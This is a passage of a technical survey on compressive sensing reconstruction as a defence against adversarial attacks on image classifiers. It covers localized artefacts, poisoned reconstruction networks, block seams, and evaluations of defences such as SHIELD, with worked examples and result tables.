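The first two terms are the usual recovery problem, where $H$ is the wavelet transform. The last term favours images far from the true one. They then discarded $z$, kept $e$, and ran ordinary $\ell_1$ minimisation on the perturbed measurements to see how $e$ actually affected the recovery.

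All four methods were vulnerable to perturbations made for them. Those made for $\ell_1$ minimisation damaged its output considerably but affected the U-net only mildly, and vice versa. Sample attacks with Fourier and cosine bases instead of wavelets had similar effects. Sparse recovery had withstood the earlier perturbations because they were designed for something else.

Darestani and colleagues plot the errors under attack but do not rank the methods by them, because each search may miss the worst perturbation. A method that looks more robust may only have faced a weaker attack. They cite an earlier study that unrolled total variation minimisation, attacked it the same way as a U-net, and found the U-net more robust. The evidence does not support choosing a classical solver over a network on the assumption that the solver is stable.

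### Why exact recovery permits local artefacts

Both groups measured damage over the whole picture. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, instead looked for damage concentrated in one place. They reconstructed artificial 256×256 pictures of ellipses by total variation minimisation. For each picture, they placed a disc with a radius of five pixels at each of 64 positions, searched for the perturbation that changed the reconstruction most within the disc, and kept the result with the largest change to any single pixel.

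The typical result was a bright spike. The perturbation itself, shown as a picture, already contained a fainter spike at the same spot, and the reconstruction enlarged it. The following figures give the height of the artefact divided by the largest pixel change in the perturbation, averaged over 50 pictures. The noise level is the perturbation's length relative to the measurements. The two networks, Tira and TiraFL, used 17% of the coefficients:

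| Noise level | Total variation, 11% measured | Total variation, 17% | Total variation, 32% | Tira | TiraFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 4% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For total variation, the enlargement is close to the undersampling factor $n/m$ (the number of pixels divided by the number of measurements), which is 9.4, 6.0 and 3.1 in the three cases. For a one-dimensional signal without noise, Alaifari and colleagues derive this from the recovery theorems.

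Let $x$ be a sparse signal and $\delta$ a spike of height 1 at a single position. Adding the spike makes $x$ only slightly less sparse, so a theorem that guarantees exact recovery at that level of sparsity covers both $x$ and $x+\delta$. Whenever the measurements equal $\Phi(x+\delta)$, the method must return the spike. The attacker does not have to submit $x+\delta$ to produce these measurements. It is enough to submit $x+e$ with

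$$e=\Phi^{*}\Phi\,\delta,$$

where $\Phi^{*}$ is the conjugate transpose. This $e$ is the spike without its unmeasured frequencies. Each of the $m$ measured waves adds at most $1/n$ to any entry, so no entry of $e$ exceeds $m/n$, and the reconstruction enlarges it at least $n/m$ times. In the $\ell_2$ norm the length grows from $\sqrt{m/n}$ to 1.

For example, suppose a row of four grey pixels is $(2,2,2,2)$, and the measurements include every frequency except the finest ripple, $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The attacker submits $(2.75,\,2.25,\,1.75,\,2.25)$. Among all rows with the same measurements, total variation minimisation selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences between neighbours, which is $(3,2,2,2)$. The attacker changed no pixel by more than 0.75, but the reconstruction has a spike of 1, which is larger by a factor of $4/3=n/m$. An attacker who controls the whole picture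 can produce the same spike with a smaller maximum change by adding a multiple of the unmeasured ripple. The row $(2.5,\,2.5,\,1.5,\,2.5)$ gives the same measurements but changes no pixel by more than 0.5.

The possible enlargement is greater when exact recovery needs fewer measurements. For random Fourier measurements and a fixed number of non-zero entries, the number needed grows only like $\log n$, so the possible enlargement grows like $n/\log n$ as the resolution increases. A method can't avoid this by never outputting spikes, because it would then fail on pictures that really contain them, such as a star in a dark sky. The networks enlarged the artefacts less at higher noise levels, but their designers had trained them on noisy measurements, which Alaifari and colleagues say makes unfamiliar details harder to recover. That trade-off may be more acceptable in image classification than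 in medical diagnosis.

The risk to a defence depends on how much it undersamples. The single-pixel camera described earlier took one reading for every 20 pixels. The argument also holds for its scrambled Hadamard patterns, so if its recovery were exact, a change of at most 5% of the pixel range could produce a full-height spike. Peck and Goossens keep between 76% and 92% of the Fourier coefficients, so $n/m$ is only 1.1 to 1.3. These figures indicate only a rough scale, because photographs are not exactly sparse and both defences tolerate some error.

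Artefacts that cover more pixels are harder to amplify. For a uniform patch of ten pixels in a one-dimensional signal, the guaranteed factor is a tenth of $n/m$, which is below 1 for all three sampling levels in the table. A defender can also limit pixel values to the valid range before classification, and many of the spikes in these experiments went far beyond that range.

### Small average errors and wrong labels

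A one-pixel spike of height 1 in a 256×256 picture produces a root-mean-square error of $1/256$. Changing every pixel by about one step on the 0–255 scale produces the same error, but nobody would notice it. An evaluation based on average error therefore rates the two as equally good reconstructions, although a doctor would not and a classifier may not either. The one-pixel attack described earlier reduced a network's accuracy to zero, and Alaifari and colleagues note that a local change with a small $\ell_2$ norm can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7.

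Spread-out errors can also have an effect far out of proportion to their size. One privacy scheme demonstrated this with a CSNet-type network trained to output adversarial pictures, which people could view but software could not recognise. CSNet first computes a rough picture from the measurements and then adds a learned correction, which normally restores detail and smooths the borders between blocks. In the modified network, the correction also contains an adversarial perturbation, so a clean incoming picture becomes adversarial during reconstruction.

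The designers tested the scheme on 1,500 greyscale pictures of 96×96 pixels, with one measurement for every ten pixels. Three classifiers recognised between 41% and 61% of the pictures that ordinary CSNet reconstructed, but 6% to 10% of those from the modified network. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of quality based on the mean squared error, fell by only 0.39 decibels, which corresponds to an increase of about 9% in that error. A second network, available to authorised users, restored recognition to between 49% and 62%.

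Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of reconstruction on labels directly, in the study that compared attackers with and without access to a learned compressive sensing model. All three of their models worked on blocks of 32×32 pixels. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 appeared earlier. Below are the changes in the success rate of targeted attacks for two other classifiers, in percentage points, when the attacker has the model and a budget of 0.005:

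| Pictures | CSNet, DenseNet-121 | CSNet, EfficientNet | ISTA-Net, DenseNet-121 | ISTA-Net, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −44.0 | −21.8 | +12.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | −35.8 | −26.2 | +24.9 | +20.3 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.6 | −3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ISTA-Net never reduced the attacker's success in these cases. Where the change is zero, the attack already succeeded at least 90% of the time on the bare classifier, which follows from how far the rate fell when the attacker lacked the model. By the same reasoning, the attack on ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 succeeded between 76% and 80% of the time on the bare classifier and at least 96% of the time with ISTA-Net in front of it. On the X-rays, CSNet lowered the success rate against DenseNet-121 by 87.6 points when the attacker lacked the model and by 0.6 points when the attacker had it.

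Cheng and colleagues suggest that complex models defend better against an attacker without access to them because they distort the perturbation more. ISTA-Net needs 38 billion operations, compared with 13 billion for CSNet and 2 billion for SDA. But distorting a perturbation doesn't remove it. ISTA-Net is an unrolled solver, so an attacker who has it can compute exact gradients and account for both the distortion and the enlargement described earlier.

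In the same study, adding a processing step after the reconstruction looked effective: reducing the number of grey levels lowered the success rate of attacks on faces from 99.7% to 36.1% for DenseNet-121 and from 100% to 39.4% for ResNet-18. The attacker had access to the compressive sensing model but did not account for the extra step, so this is again a static result.

### Placing a learned reconstruction before a classifier

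If a reconstruction enlarges perturbations, the classifier can withstand only smaller perturbations of the input, as with the factor $\kappa$ in the robust width theorem. A classifier's label must jump somewhere, because a yes-or-no question such as whether a picture contains a cat has no intermediate answer. Antun and colleagues point out that a reconstruction need not have such jumps, so a defender should treat large ones in its output as an avoidable weakness.

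With stronger undersampling, reconstruction can enlarge a perturbation more, and the network has to fill in more of the image. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* lists realistic but false details as a risk of learned reconstruction and says the risk grows as the number of measurements falls. A defender who does not need to save measurements has little reason to accept this risk.

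Learned reconstruction also works poorly with random or changing measurements. Of the five networks that Antun and colleagues could test with more measurements than in training, three got worse and one did not improve. A network meant for random masks therefore needs training on many of them. Darestani and colleagues also found false patterns in some brain scans reconstructed by networks trained on knee scans. Wavelet recovery lost about as much quality when they tuned it on one type of scan and used it on the other, so avoiding training does not remove this problem.

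A defender who gets the reconstruction network from someone else has to test it with the classifier attached. The privacy network would fail this test because accuracy collapses on clean pictures. The poisoned models of Cheng and colleagues are harder to detect. On chest X-rays, a poisoned CSNet in front of a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the targeted class but by only 0.25 on the other classes, and the average structural similarity between original and reconstructed pictures fell by about 0.01. If the targeted class is rare, overall accuracy barely changes, so the defender has to check each class separately.

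## Why blockwise reconstruction leaves discontinuities

Many compressive sensing systems process a picture in blocks. Cheng and colleagues' three models used blocks of 32×32 pixels, ComDefend works patch by patch, and Bafna and colleagues suggested correcting large photographs block by block. Processing in blocks saves memory and time, but it often introduces block discontinuities, which are jumps in pixel values where two blocks meet.

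### One small matrix for every block

Gan (2007), in *Block Compressed Sensing of Natural Images*, proposed cutting the image into square blocks of $B\times B$ pixels and measuring each with the same small matrix $\Phi_B$. If $x_i$ lists the pixels of block $i$, its measurements are

$$y_i=\Phi_B x_i .$$

As *CSMCNet* (2021) points out, this is the same as measuring the whole picture with a matrix that repeats $\Phi_B$ along its diagonal and is zero everywhere else:

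$$\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}\Phi_B&0&\cdots&0\\0&\Phi_B&\cdots&0\\\vdots&&\ddots&\vdots\\0&0&\cdots&\Phi_B\end{pmatrix}.$$

Measuring a picture in blocks takes much less memory and computation than measuring it whole. A 256×256 picture has 65,536 pixels, so a sampling ratio of 25% means 16,384 measurements. A matrix for the whole picture has $16{,}384\times65{,}536$ entries, about 1.07 billion, and takes up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A 32×32 block has 1,024 pixels and needs 256 measurements, so $\Phi_B$ has 262,144 entries and takes up about a megabyte. Measuring all 64 blocks takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

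*Block-Based Compressed Sensing of Images and Video* (Fowler, Mun and Tramel, 2010) gives memory and computation as the main reasons for using blocks. *Deep Learning for Block-level Compressive Video Sensing* (Pei, Liu and Ling, 2020) adds that a camera can transmit each block's measurements before it has finished the rest of the picture. *Multi-Channel Deep Networks for Block-Based Image Compressive Sensing* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2019) notes that learning a matrix for the whole picture, rather than for a block, takes so many weights that the network easily overfits its training data.

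These reasons do not apply to every defence. Peck and Goossens measure the image with a randomly masked Fourier transform, which a computer can apply quickly without storing a matrix. They can therefore reconstruct the whole image at once, which avoids block borders.

Measurements of one block also cannot help reconstruct another. Suppose a picture has 1,000 large wavelet coefficients, and 300 of them describe fine detail in a single 32×32 block. That block has only 256 measurements, too few to determine 300 coefficients even if their positions were known, while smooth blocks have more than they need. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed BCS-Net, a network that accepts a different sampling ratio for each block.

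### Why the errors do not match at a border

A row of sixteen pixels has values that rise steadily from 0 to 15. It is divided into two blocks of eight, and the only measurement kept for each block is its average, 3.5 for the first and 11.5 for the second. The sparsest block with a given average is a constant one, so the reconstruction is eight pixels of 3.5 followed by eight of 11.5. The values jump by 8 at the border, where the original row rose by 1.

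Both blocks fit their measurements perfectly, so the algorithm has no sign that anything is wrong. The last pixel of the first block is 3.5 too low and the first pixel of the second is 3.5 too high. If $e_L$ and $e_R$ are the errors to the left and right of a border, then

$$\text{reconstructed jump}=\text{original step}+(e_R-e_L).$$

If the errors on both sides of a block border were equal, they would cancel and leave no seam. Neighbouring pixels inside a block come from the same computation and often have similar errors, but pixels on opposite sides of a border come from separate computations with different measurements. If both errors have typical size $\sigma$ and correlation $r$, their difference has typical size $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is zero for $r=1$ and about $1.4\sigma$ for unrelated errors. On the ramp, the errors are exactly opposite, which is the worst case, and their difference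 is $2\sigma=7$.

### Sampling ratio and block size

More measurements reduce the errors, which makes the jumps smaller. If the system also measured the slope of each block, it could recover the ramp exactly. Photographs need more measurements because they contain finer detail, but their errors and jumps also tend to shrink as measurements are added.

Coluccia, Valsesia and Magli (2013), in *Smoothness-Constrained Image Recovery from Block-Based Random Projections*, reconstructed seven greyscale photographs from 32×32 blocks, solving each block on its own by total variation minimisation. With 73 measurements per block, a sampling ratio of 7%, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) averaged 23.6 decibels. With 289 measurements, or 28%, it averaged 27.7. PSNR is defined as

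$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

so these figures correspond to typical errors of about 17 and 10 grey levels. If the errors on the two sides of a border were unrelated, they would add jumps of about 24 and 15 grey levels. Coluccia and colleagues likewise report that the seams are worst when each block has few measurements.

Pei and colleagues found a similar improvement with 16×16 blocks. On frames from a standard test video, total variation minimisation reached 23.9 decibels at a 10% sampling ratio and 32.2 at 40%. Their own network reached about 31.6 and 37.3, but they trained and tested it on frames from the same video, which favours the network.

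Larger blocks have fewer borders. A block of $B\times B$ pixels has $4B-4$ pixels on its edge. At a 25% sampling ratio, the trade-off with the size of the matrix is as follows:

| Block | Pixels on the block's edge | Measurements per block | Entries in $\Phi_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 43.75% | 16 | 1,024 |
| 16×16 | 23.4% | 64 | 16,384 |
| 32×32 | 12.1% | 256 | 262,144 |
| 64×64 | 6.2% | 1,024 | 4,194,304 |

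A larger block also makes better use of the same number of measurements. If the sixteen-pixel ramp were a single block, its two measurements could be the average and the slope, and the reconstruction would be exact. But larger blocks need more computation, and *CSMCNet* uses 16×16 blocks as a compromise between computation and quality.

JPEG compression divides pictures into 8×8 blocks, the size with the most edge pixels in the table, and it also produces seams when the compression is strong. Unlike compressive sensing, JPEG chooses which coefficients to keep based on the picture. If it keeps the average and the largest cosine coefficient of each half of the ramp, the pixels at the border become 6.7 and 8.3, a step of 1.7 instead of 8. The step returns to 8 only if JPEG keeps just the averages.

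### Why average error is a poor measure of seams

Coluccia and colleagues warn that a higher PSNR does not necessarily mean the blocks are less visible. Replacing each half of the ramp with its average leaves a seam where the halves meet, yet the mean squared error is 5.25 and the PSNR is 40.9 decibels, which would normally count as excellent. Brightening every pixel of the original ramp by 2.3 gives practically the same PSNR without any seam.

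A more direct measure compares the average difference between neighbouring pixels across block borders with the average difference inside blocks. Both averages are 1 in the original ramp, but in the reconstruction they are 8 across the border and 0 inside the blocks. In a photograph, the two averages should be nearly equal, because the positions of objects in a scene don't depend on the grid.

Coluccia and colleagues also report structural similarity (SSIM), which compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small neighbourhoods and equals 1 for identical pictures. SSIM is more sensitive to structure than PSNR, but it still covers the whole picture, so it does not measure the block borders separately.

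### ReconNet and filtering afterwards

*ReconNet* (Kulkarni, Lohit and colleagues, 2016) replaced the slow iterative solver with a trained network that reconstructs each block separately. The network's first layer turns the measurements of a 33×33 block into a rough image, and six convolutional layers refine it. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the network on 21,760 patches to minimise the squared error within each patch. This objective does not penalise mismatches between neighbouring blocks.

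To remove the seams, they joined the blocks and applied BM3D, a general denoiser that finds similar patches in a picture and filters them together. The table gives the average PSNR on their test pictures, with TVAL3, a total variation solver, for comparison:

| Sampling ratio | ReconNet | ReconNet, then BM3D | TVAL3 | TVAL3, then BM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.54 | 25.92 | 27.84 | 27.87 |
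| 10% | 22.68 | 23.23 | 22.84 | 22.86 |
| 4% | 19.99 | 20.44 | 18.39 | 18.40 |
| 1% | 17.27 | 17.55 | 11.31 | 11.34 |

Filtering raised ReconNet's PSNR by at most 0.55 decibels, which reduces mean squared error by about 12%. But it lowered the PSNR of a fingerprint image at a 25% sampling ratio from 25.57 to 25.13 decibels, probably because the filter smoothed away some of the ridges.

BM3D needs an estimate of the noise, and the way this was set may explain why the filter barely improved TVAL3's reconstructions. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-iterative Reconstruction of Compressively Sensed Images*, a follow-up to ReconNet, estimates the noise from how badly each reconstructed block fits its measurements and gives BM3D the median over all blocks. But blocks can fit their measurements perfectly and still meet at a seam. Both halves of the ramp fit theirs perfectly, so the estimated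 noise would be zero and BM3D would leave the jump of 8 in place. If the 2016 tests used the same rule, the filter would do little for a solver such as TVAL3, which fits the measurements closely.

In *Image Restoration from Patch-based Compressed Sensing Measurement* (2017), BM3D worked well at high sampling ratios but left visible blocks at low ones. A network trained to remove the seams between blocks did better than BM3D when each was applied to the output of TVAL3, ReconNet and a third reconstruction method.

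### Smoothing between iterations

Measuring in blocks does not force anyone to reconstruct in blocks. Fowler and colleagues define the method as independent measurement followed by joint reconstruction. Gan's algorithm already worked along these lines. In the form that Zhou and colleagues give, each round first corrects every block $\hat{x}_i$ so that it fits its measurements, and then denoises the whole picture:

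$$r_i=\hat{x}_i+\Phi_B^{*}\,(y_i-\Phi_B\hat{x}_i),\qquad \hat{X}\leftarrow H(R).$$

Here $\Phi_B^{*}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi_B$, $R$ is the image assembled from the corrected blocks $r_i$, and $H$ is hard thresholding in a transform of the whole image.

The ramp shows how the two steps work together, with a simpler smoother in place of $H$. This smoother replaces each pixel of the two constant blocks with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The pixels at the border become 6.17 and 8.83, but the average of the first block rises from 3.5 to 3.83. The correction therefore subtracts 0.33 from every pixel in that block and adds 0.33 to every pixel in the other. The border pixels are now 5.83 and 9.17, so one round reduces the jump from 8 to 3.3. Further rounds reduce it to about 1.5 using only the same two measurements.

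Joint reconstruction does not always have this effect. Suppose the algorithm minimises total variation over all sixteen pixels while holding the two averages at 3.5 and 11.5. Any such row must rise by at least 8 in total, and the two constant blocks rise by exactly 8. One large step has no more total variation than several small ones that add up to the same rise, so the algorithm returns the same jump as before.

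### Overlapping blocks

Another remedy is to overlap the blocks and average the results. Suppose a second grid on the ramp starts four pixels later, so that one of its blocks crosses the old border. Its averages are 1.5 for the first four pixels, 7.5 for the middle eight and 13.5 for the last four. Averaging the two reconstructions gives 2.5 for the first four pixels, then 5.5, 9.5 and 12.5 for each following group of four. The largest jump falls from 8 to 4, but there are three jumps instead of one, and the row needs five measurements instead of two. A defender who already has the full picture can take these extra measurements, though this takes more computation.

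Coluccia and colleagues use a narrower overlap. They extend each 30×30-pixel block by one pixel on every side and measure it with a matrix designed to give a quick preview. With 64 measurements per block, the preview is an 8×8 picture, which they enlarge and merge with the neighbouring previews to estimate the pixels along each border. They then minimise total variation within each block, requiring its outer rows and columns to stay close to the estimated edges of the adjacent blocks. The preview serves as a first guess, so the solver only has to recover the difference. Because the border estimates are computed first, the solver can still process all the blocks in parallel.

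They compared this with separate reconstruction and with BCS-SPL, a descendant of Gan's algorithm that smooths the whole picture between iterations. All three used nearly the same total number of measurements. These are averages over the seven pictures:

| Method | PSNR, 7% measured | SSIM, 7% | PSNR, 28% measured | SSIM, 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each block separately | 23.6 | 0.71 | 27.7 | 0.89 |
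| Smoothing between iterations | 24.4 | 0.75 | 28.9 | 0.90 |
| Overlap and border conditions | 25.4 | 0.81 | 28.1 | 0.89 |

The border conditions helped most when measurements were scarce. At the higher ratio, separate reconstruction was already fairly accurate, and smoothing the whole picture gave the better average. Part of the gain at 7% may come from the special matrix, since the other two methods used random Gaussian measurements without a preview. Coluccia and colleagues also tested an ideal version that used the true border pixels, and reported that estimating them instead lost 0.1 to 0.3 decibels, though their figures for one picture, of peppers, show a loss of nearly 1 decibel.

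*Bayesian method for image recovery from block compressive sensing* (2016) changes the transform instead of the blocks. It uses a lapped transform, whose basis elements extend across block borders, and needs no separate filter to remove the seams.

### Networks that refine the whole picture

CSNet, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, measures an image in blocks but applies its learned correction to the whole image. *Deep Networks for Compressed Image Sensing* (2017) relates this design to the older algorithms that alternate between correcting blocks and smoothing the image. CSNet's refining layers can correct both sides of a block border together because they extend across it, unlike ReconNet's convolutional layers, which stop at the edge of each block.

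BCS-Net follows Gan's iteration more closely. Each stage corrects each block using its measurements, then applies a trained denoiser to the whole image. Zhou and colleagues developed it partly because earlier networks still produced seams, especially at very low sampling ratios.

Recent work continues to measure in blocks and reconstruct the picture as a whole. *Dual-Path Hyperprior Informed Deep Unfolding Network for Image Compressive Sensing* (2026) uses one branch to learn additional information about the picture and its gradients, and another to reconstruct the picture in stages using that information. It describes seams as inherent in blockwise processing, even with a denoiser such as BM3D. *Beyond Single Solution* (2026), which also reconstructs in stages, describes whole-image networks as effective at suppressing seams. Its examples include NL-CSNet, which uses attention to relate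 distant parts of a picture, and CSformer, which is based on a transformer.

Refining the whole image can still leave seams, because the networks used for this are usually trained to minimise average error, and a faint seam adds little to that average. Refinement also loses some of the computational savings of working in blocks. Zhou and colleagues note that denoising the full image in every round of Gan's method considerably increases the computation needed for reconstruction.

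## What block discontinuities offer to attackers and to detectors

Blockwise reconstruction leaves seams at fixed positions that attackers and defenders can both know. An attacker might use the reconstruction to put false edges into a picture, and a defender might look for unusual jumps at the block borders. No published experiment appears to isolate either effect in a compressive sensing defence. An evaluator could do so by reconstructing the same block measurements both block by block and as a whole picture, then attacking both versions. The defences with the most developed theory have no block borders to test, because Dhaliwal and Hambrook treat the picture as a single vector and Peck and Goossens transform it whole. The closest measurements come from defences that use JPEG compression or patches. Otherwise, small worked examples can show which effects are possible, but not how much they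 matter for photographs.

### Perturbations that survive blockwise measurement

When the earlier sixteen-pixel ramp is reconstructed from its two block averages, 3.5 and 11.5, it jumps by 8 at the border between the blocks. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$. Adding $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to alternate pixels doesn't change the reconstruction, because the changes cancel in each block's average.

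If the attacker instead subtracts $\epsilon$ from every pixel in the first block and adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel in the second, the averages become $3.5-\epsilon$ and $11.5+\epsilon$. Averaging preserves the whole perturbation, and the jump grows to $8+2\epsilon$. Reversing the signs shrinks the jump to $8-2\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=1$, the jump is 10 in the first case and 6 in the second.

This is the blockwise version of brightening the grey picture. The attacker puts a step of $2\epsilon$ into the incoming picture, and the reconstruction does not amplify it, because no perturbation within the budget can move an average by more than $\epsilon$.

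A small perturbation can enlarge the jump between blocks if the reconstruction uses a hard threshold. Suppose the defender also measures each block's slope (its inner product with a straight ramp of unit norm) and keeps this coefficient only if it is at least 6.4. In both blocks the coefficient is $\sqrt{42}\approx6.48$, so the defender recovers the picture exactly, with a step of 1 at the border. If the attacker raises the first four pixels of each block by 0.04 and lowers the last four by 0.04, both coefficients fall to 6.38. The defender then drops them, the blocks become constant again, and the jump grows from 1 to 8. This attack requires coefficients close to the threshold, and it changes the label only if the classifier responds to edges at the block borders.

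### Analysing one block at a time

When the defender reconstructs each block separately, an input pixel affects only its own block in the output. The Jacobian $J$ of the reconstruction, which an attacker needs to compute the gradient, is therefore zero except in square blocks along its diagonal. For a 256×256 image in 32×32 blocks, at most 67 million of the 4.3 billion entries in $J$ are nonzero.

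This saves work for an attacker who can run the reconstruction but not differentiate it. The attacker can change one pixel in each of the 64 blocks at once and observe 64 separate responses. Measuring all of $J$ takes 1,024 of these simultaneous changes instead of 65,536 single-pixel changes. The shortcut stops working if a filter or network refines the whole picture afterwards, because the responses overlap.

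Secret measurement patterns are also easier to recover when the camera uses the same small matrix for every block. Suppose an attacker can show scenes to the camera and see its readings. Learning a matrix for the whole picture by lighting one pixel per scene takes 65,536 scenes. If the blocks share a matrix, each scene can light a pixel at a different position in each block and reveal 64 of the matrix's 1,024 columns, so the attacker needs only 16 scenes.

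### What false edges cost in clean accuracy

JPEG gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a classifier loses to blockwise processing, although JPEG also removes detail, which accounts for some of the loss. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested a ResNet-50, without retraining, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 75.6% without compression, 74.2% at JPEG quality 80, 71.5% at quality 40 and 67.7% at quality 20. Evans and colleagues, also without retraining, found larger losses at quality 25, of 12.6 and 13.8 percentage points for two ResNets and 9.3 and 10.2 for two vision transformers.

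The best available attempt to separate seams from lost detail compares JPEG with JPEG2000, which applies a wavelet transform to the whole picture and leaves no block borders. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, adjusted both methods to the same PSNR and passed the results to an Inception network. They used 1,000 photographs and static attacks, three of them one-step attacks with different budgets and the fourth BIM. Averaging the four accuracies at each setting gives:

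| PSNR after compression | JPEG | JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 decibels | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| 25 decibels | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| 28 decibels | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| 31 decibels | 23.6 | 24.2 |

JPEG2000 has a clear advantage only at 23 decibels, where JPEG's seams are most visible. This would be consistent with false edges at the seams reducing accuracy. But the two methods also use different transforms and discard different detail, so their pictures differ in more than the seams even at equal PSNR. Aydemir and colleagues expected seams to reduce accuracy because they fall at the same positions in every picture. They do not report results for unattacked pictures, which would have tested this more directly.

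Retraining the classifier on processed pictures can reduce the loss, as it did for ComDefend on CIFAR-10. Das and colleagues retrained networks at eight JPEG qualities, and each did best on pictures compressed at the quality it had trained on. Under strong perturbations, retraining added more than 7 points of accuracy. Bafna and colleagues expected that correcting large photographs block by block would require a network trained on blockwise compressed pictures, but did not try it.

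A more extreme case suggests that networks can learn to cope with badly broken blocks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to scramble or encrypt the pixels within each block, both in training and in use. It reports more than 90% accuracy on clean images, similar accuracy under conventional attacks, and good results against its own adaptive attacks. This robustness depends on the key and a specially trained network, so it is weak evidence about ordinary reconstruction.

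### Random compression in each block

SHIELD makes the differences between blocks part of the defence. It cuts a 299×299 photograph into 8×8-pixel blocks and compresses each as a JPEG at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Neighbouring blocks get different qualities three times out of four, and the random draw changes the seams from one run to the next. Four networks, each retrained on pictures of one quality, then vote on the label. Das and colleagues expected the random choices to make the processing hard for an attacker to estimate, and the rounding in JPEG to block the gradients.

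Das and colleagues did not account for the defence when they generated their attacks. BIM with a budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 7.5% without SHIELD and 65.6% with it. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to 18.4% and 59.3%, respectively. SHIELD lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 72.1%. Das and colleagues mentioned BPDA and a differentiable version of JPEG as possible ways around the compression, but tested neither against SHIELD.

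Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), five of whom had also worked on the original defence, re-examined it in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. SHIELD's roughly 1,400 blocks allow far too many combinations to try, but an attacker does not have to guess the right one. JPEG processes each block on its own, so each block has only four possible versions, and an attacker can produce them all by compressing the whole picture once at each quality.

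Cornelius and colleagues therefore averaged the networks' outputs over the four compressed pictures, and computed gradients through the differentiable version of JPEG. They ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255 and the least likely label as the target. SHIELD's accuracy depended on what the attacker had:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy |
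|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3 |
| An ordinary ResNet-50, no knowledge of the defence | 38.1 |
| The settings, and four networks the attacker has trained | 21.4 |
| The settings, and one of the defender's four networks | 20.3 |
| The settings and all four networks | 1.7 |

With full access, the attack also produced the attacker's chosen label on 64.3% of the pictures. That share fell to 48.9% for networks trained from scratch on compressed pictures instead of retrained from a common starting point. Their accuracy was still only 2.2%, so the attack caused almost as many errors, but fewer of them had the label the attacker chose.

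SHIELD's published code cropped each picture to its centre during testing, and the attacks had not taken this into account. Cornelius and colleagues noticed the problem when their adversarial pictures failed against the released code but worked against another implementation with the same settings. Further tests showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to SHIELD's originally reported robustness, and they removed it for their own evaluation.

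The larger budget may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but all the attacks in the table used the same budget. Random variation from block to block evidently gave little protection once the attacker could average over it. The study did not test whether the seams themselves made the attack easier.

### Overlapping patches

*Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018) uses a method closer to compressive sensing. It rebuilds each 16×16 patch by combining four or five entries from dictionaries of clean patches. A greedy algorithm selects the entries one at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap by 75%, and averaging the overlaps smooths the borders.

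The argument for robustness is that sparse patches leave the attacker fewer directions to work in. For patches of $P\times P$ pixels with $\kappa$ dictionary entries each, the perturbation needed ideally grows by a factor of $P/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is 8 for $P=16$ and $\kappa=4$. This assumes that the patches do not overlap. Overlap reduces the seams between blocks, but it can also give the attacker more freedom. At 75% overlap both horizontally and vertically, each pixel belongs to 16 patches, so up to 16 times as many directions can survive and the ideal factor may fall to 2.

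Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on reconstructed ImageNet photographs and measured clean accuracy of 69.0% to 71.8%, depending on the settings. When the attacker knew the network but ignored the reconstruction, accuracy under DeepFool was 64.4% with the most robust setting. In a white-box test that they equate with BPDA, accuracy under DeepFool fell to 13.0%.

They raised it to 34.3% by drawing a random fifth of the dictionary for each patch and choosing at random between the two best matches. But they do not report using expectation over transformation, so some of the gain may come from noisy gradients. As with SHIELD, no test compares overlapping with separate patches under attack, so the effect of the seams is unknown.

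### Comparing outputs before and after reconstruction

A defender can also use reconstruction to detect an attack instead of removing it. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2018, simplifies the incoming picture $x'$, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours. The classifier then labels both versions. If $p$ lists the probabilities it assigns to the classes, and $R$ is the simplification or reconstruction, the detector computes

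$$d=\|p(x')-p(R(x'))\|_1$$

and raises an alarm when $d$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose a clean cat picture gets probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and 0.85 and 0.15 after reconstruction. Then $d$ is 0.1. If an attack changes the first pair to 0.1 and 0.9, and reconstruction restores it to 0.8 and 0.2, $d$ is 1.4. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two cases.

When compression lowers clean accuracy, a detector that raises an alarm at every change of label will raise false alarms. In the tests by Das and colleagues, JPEG at quality 20 lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, so it must have changed the label of at least 7.9% of the clean photographs. Such a detector would reject all of those. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

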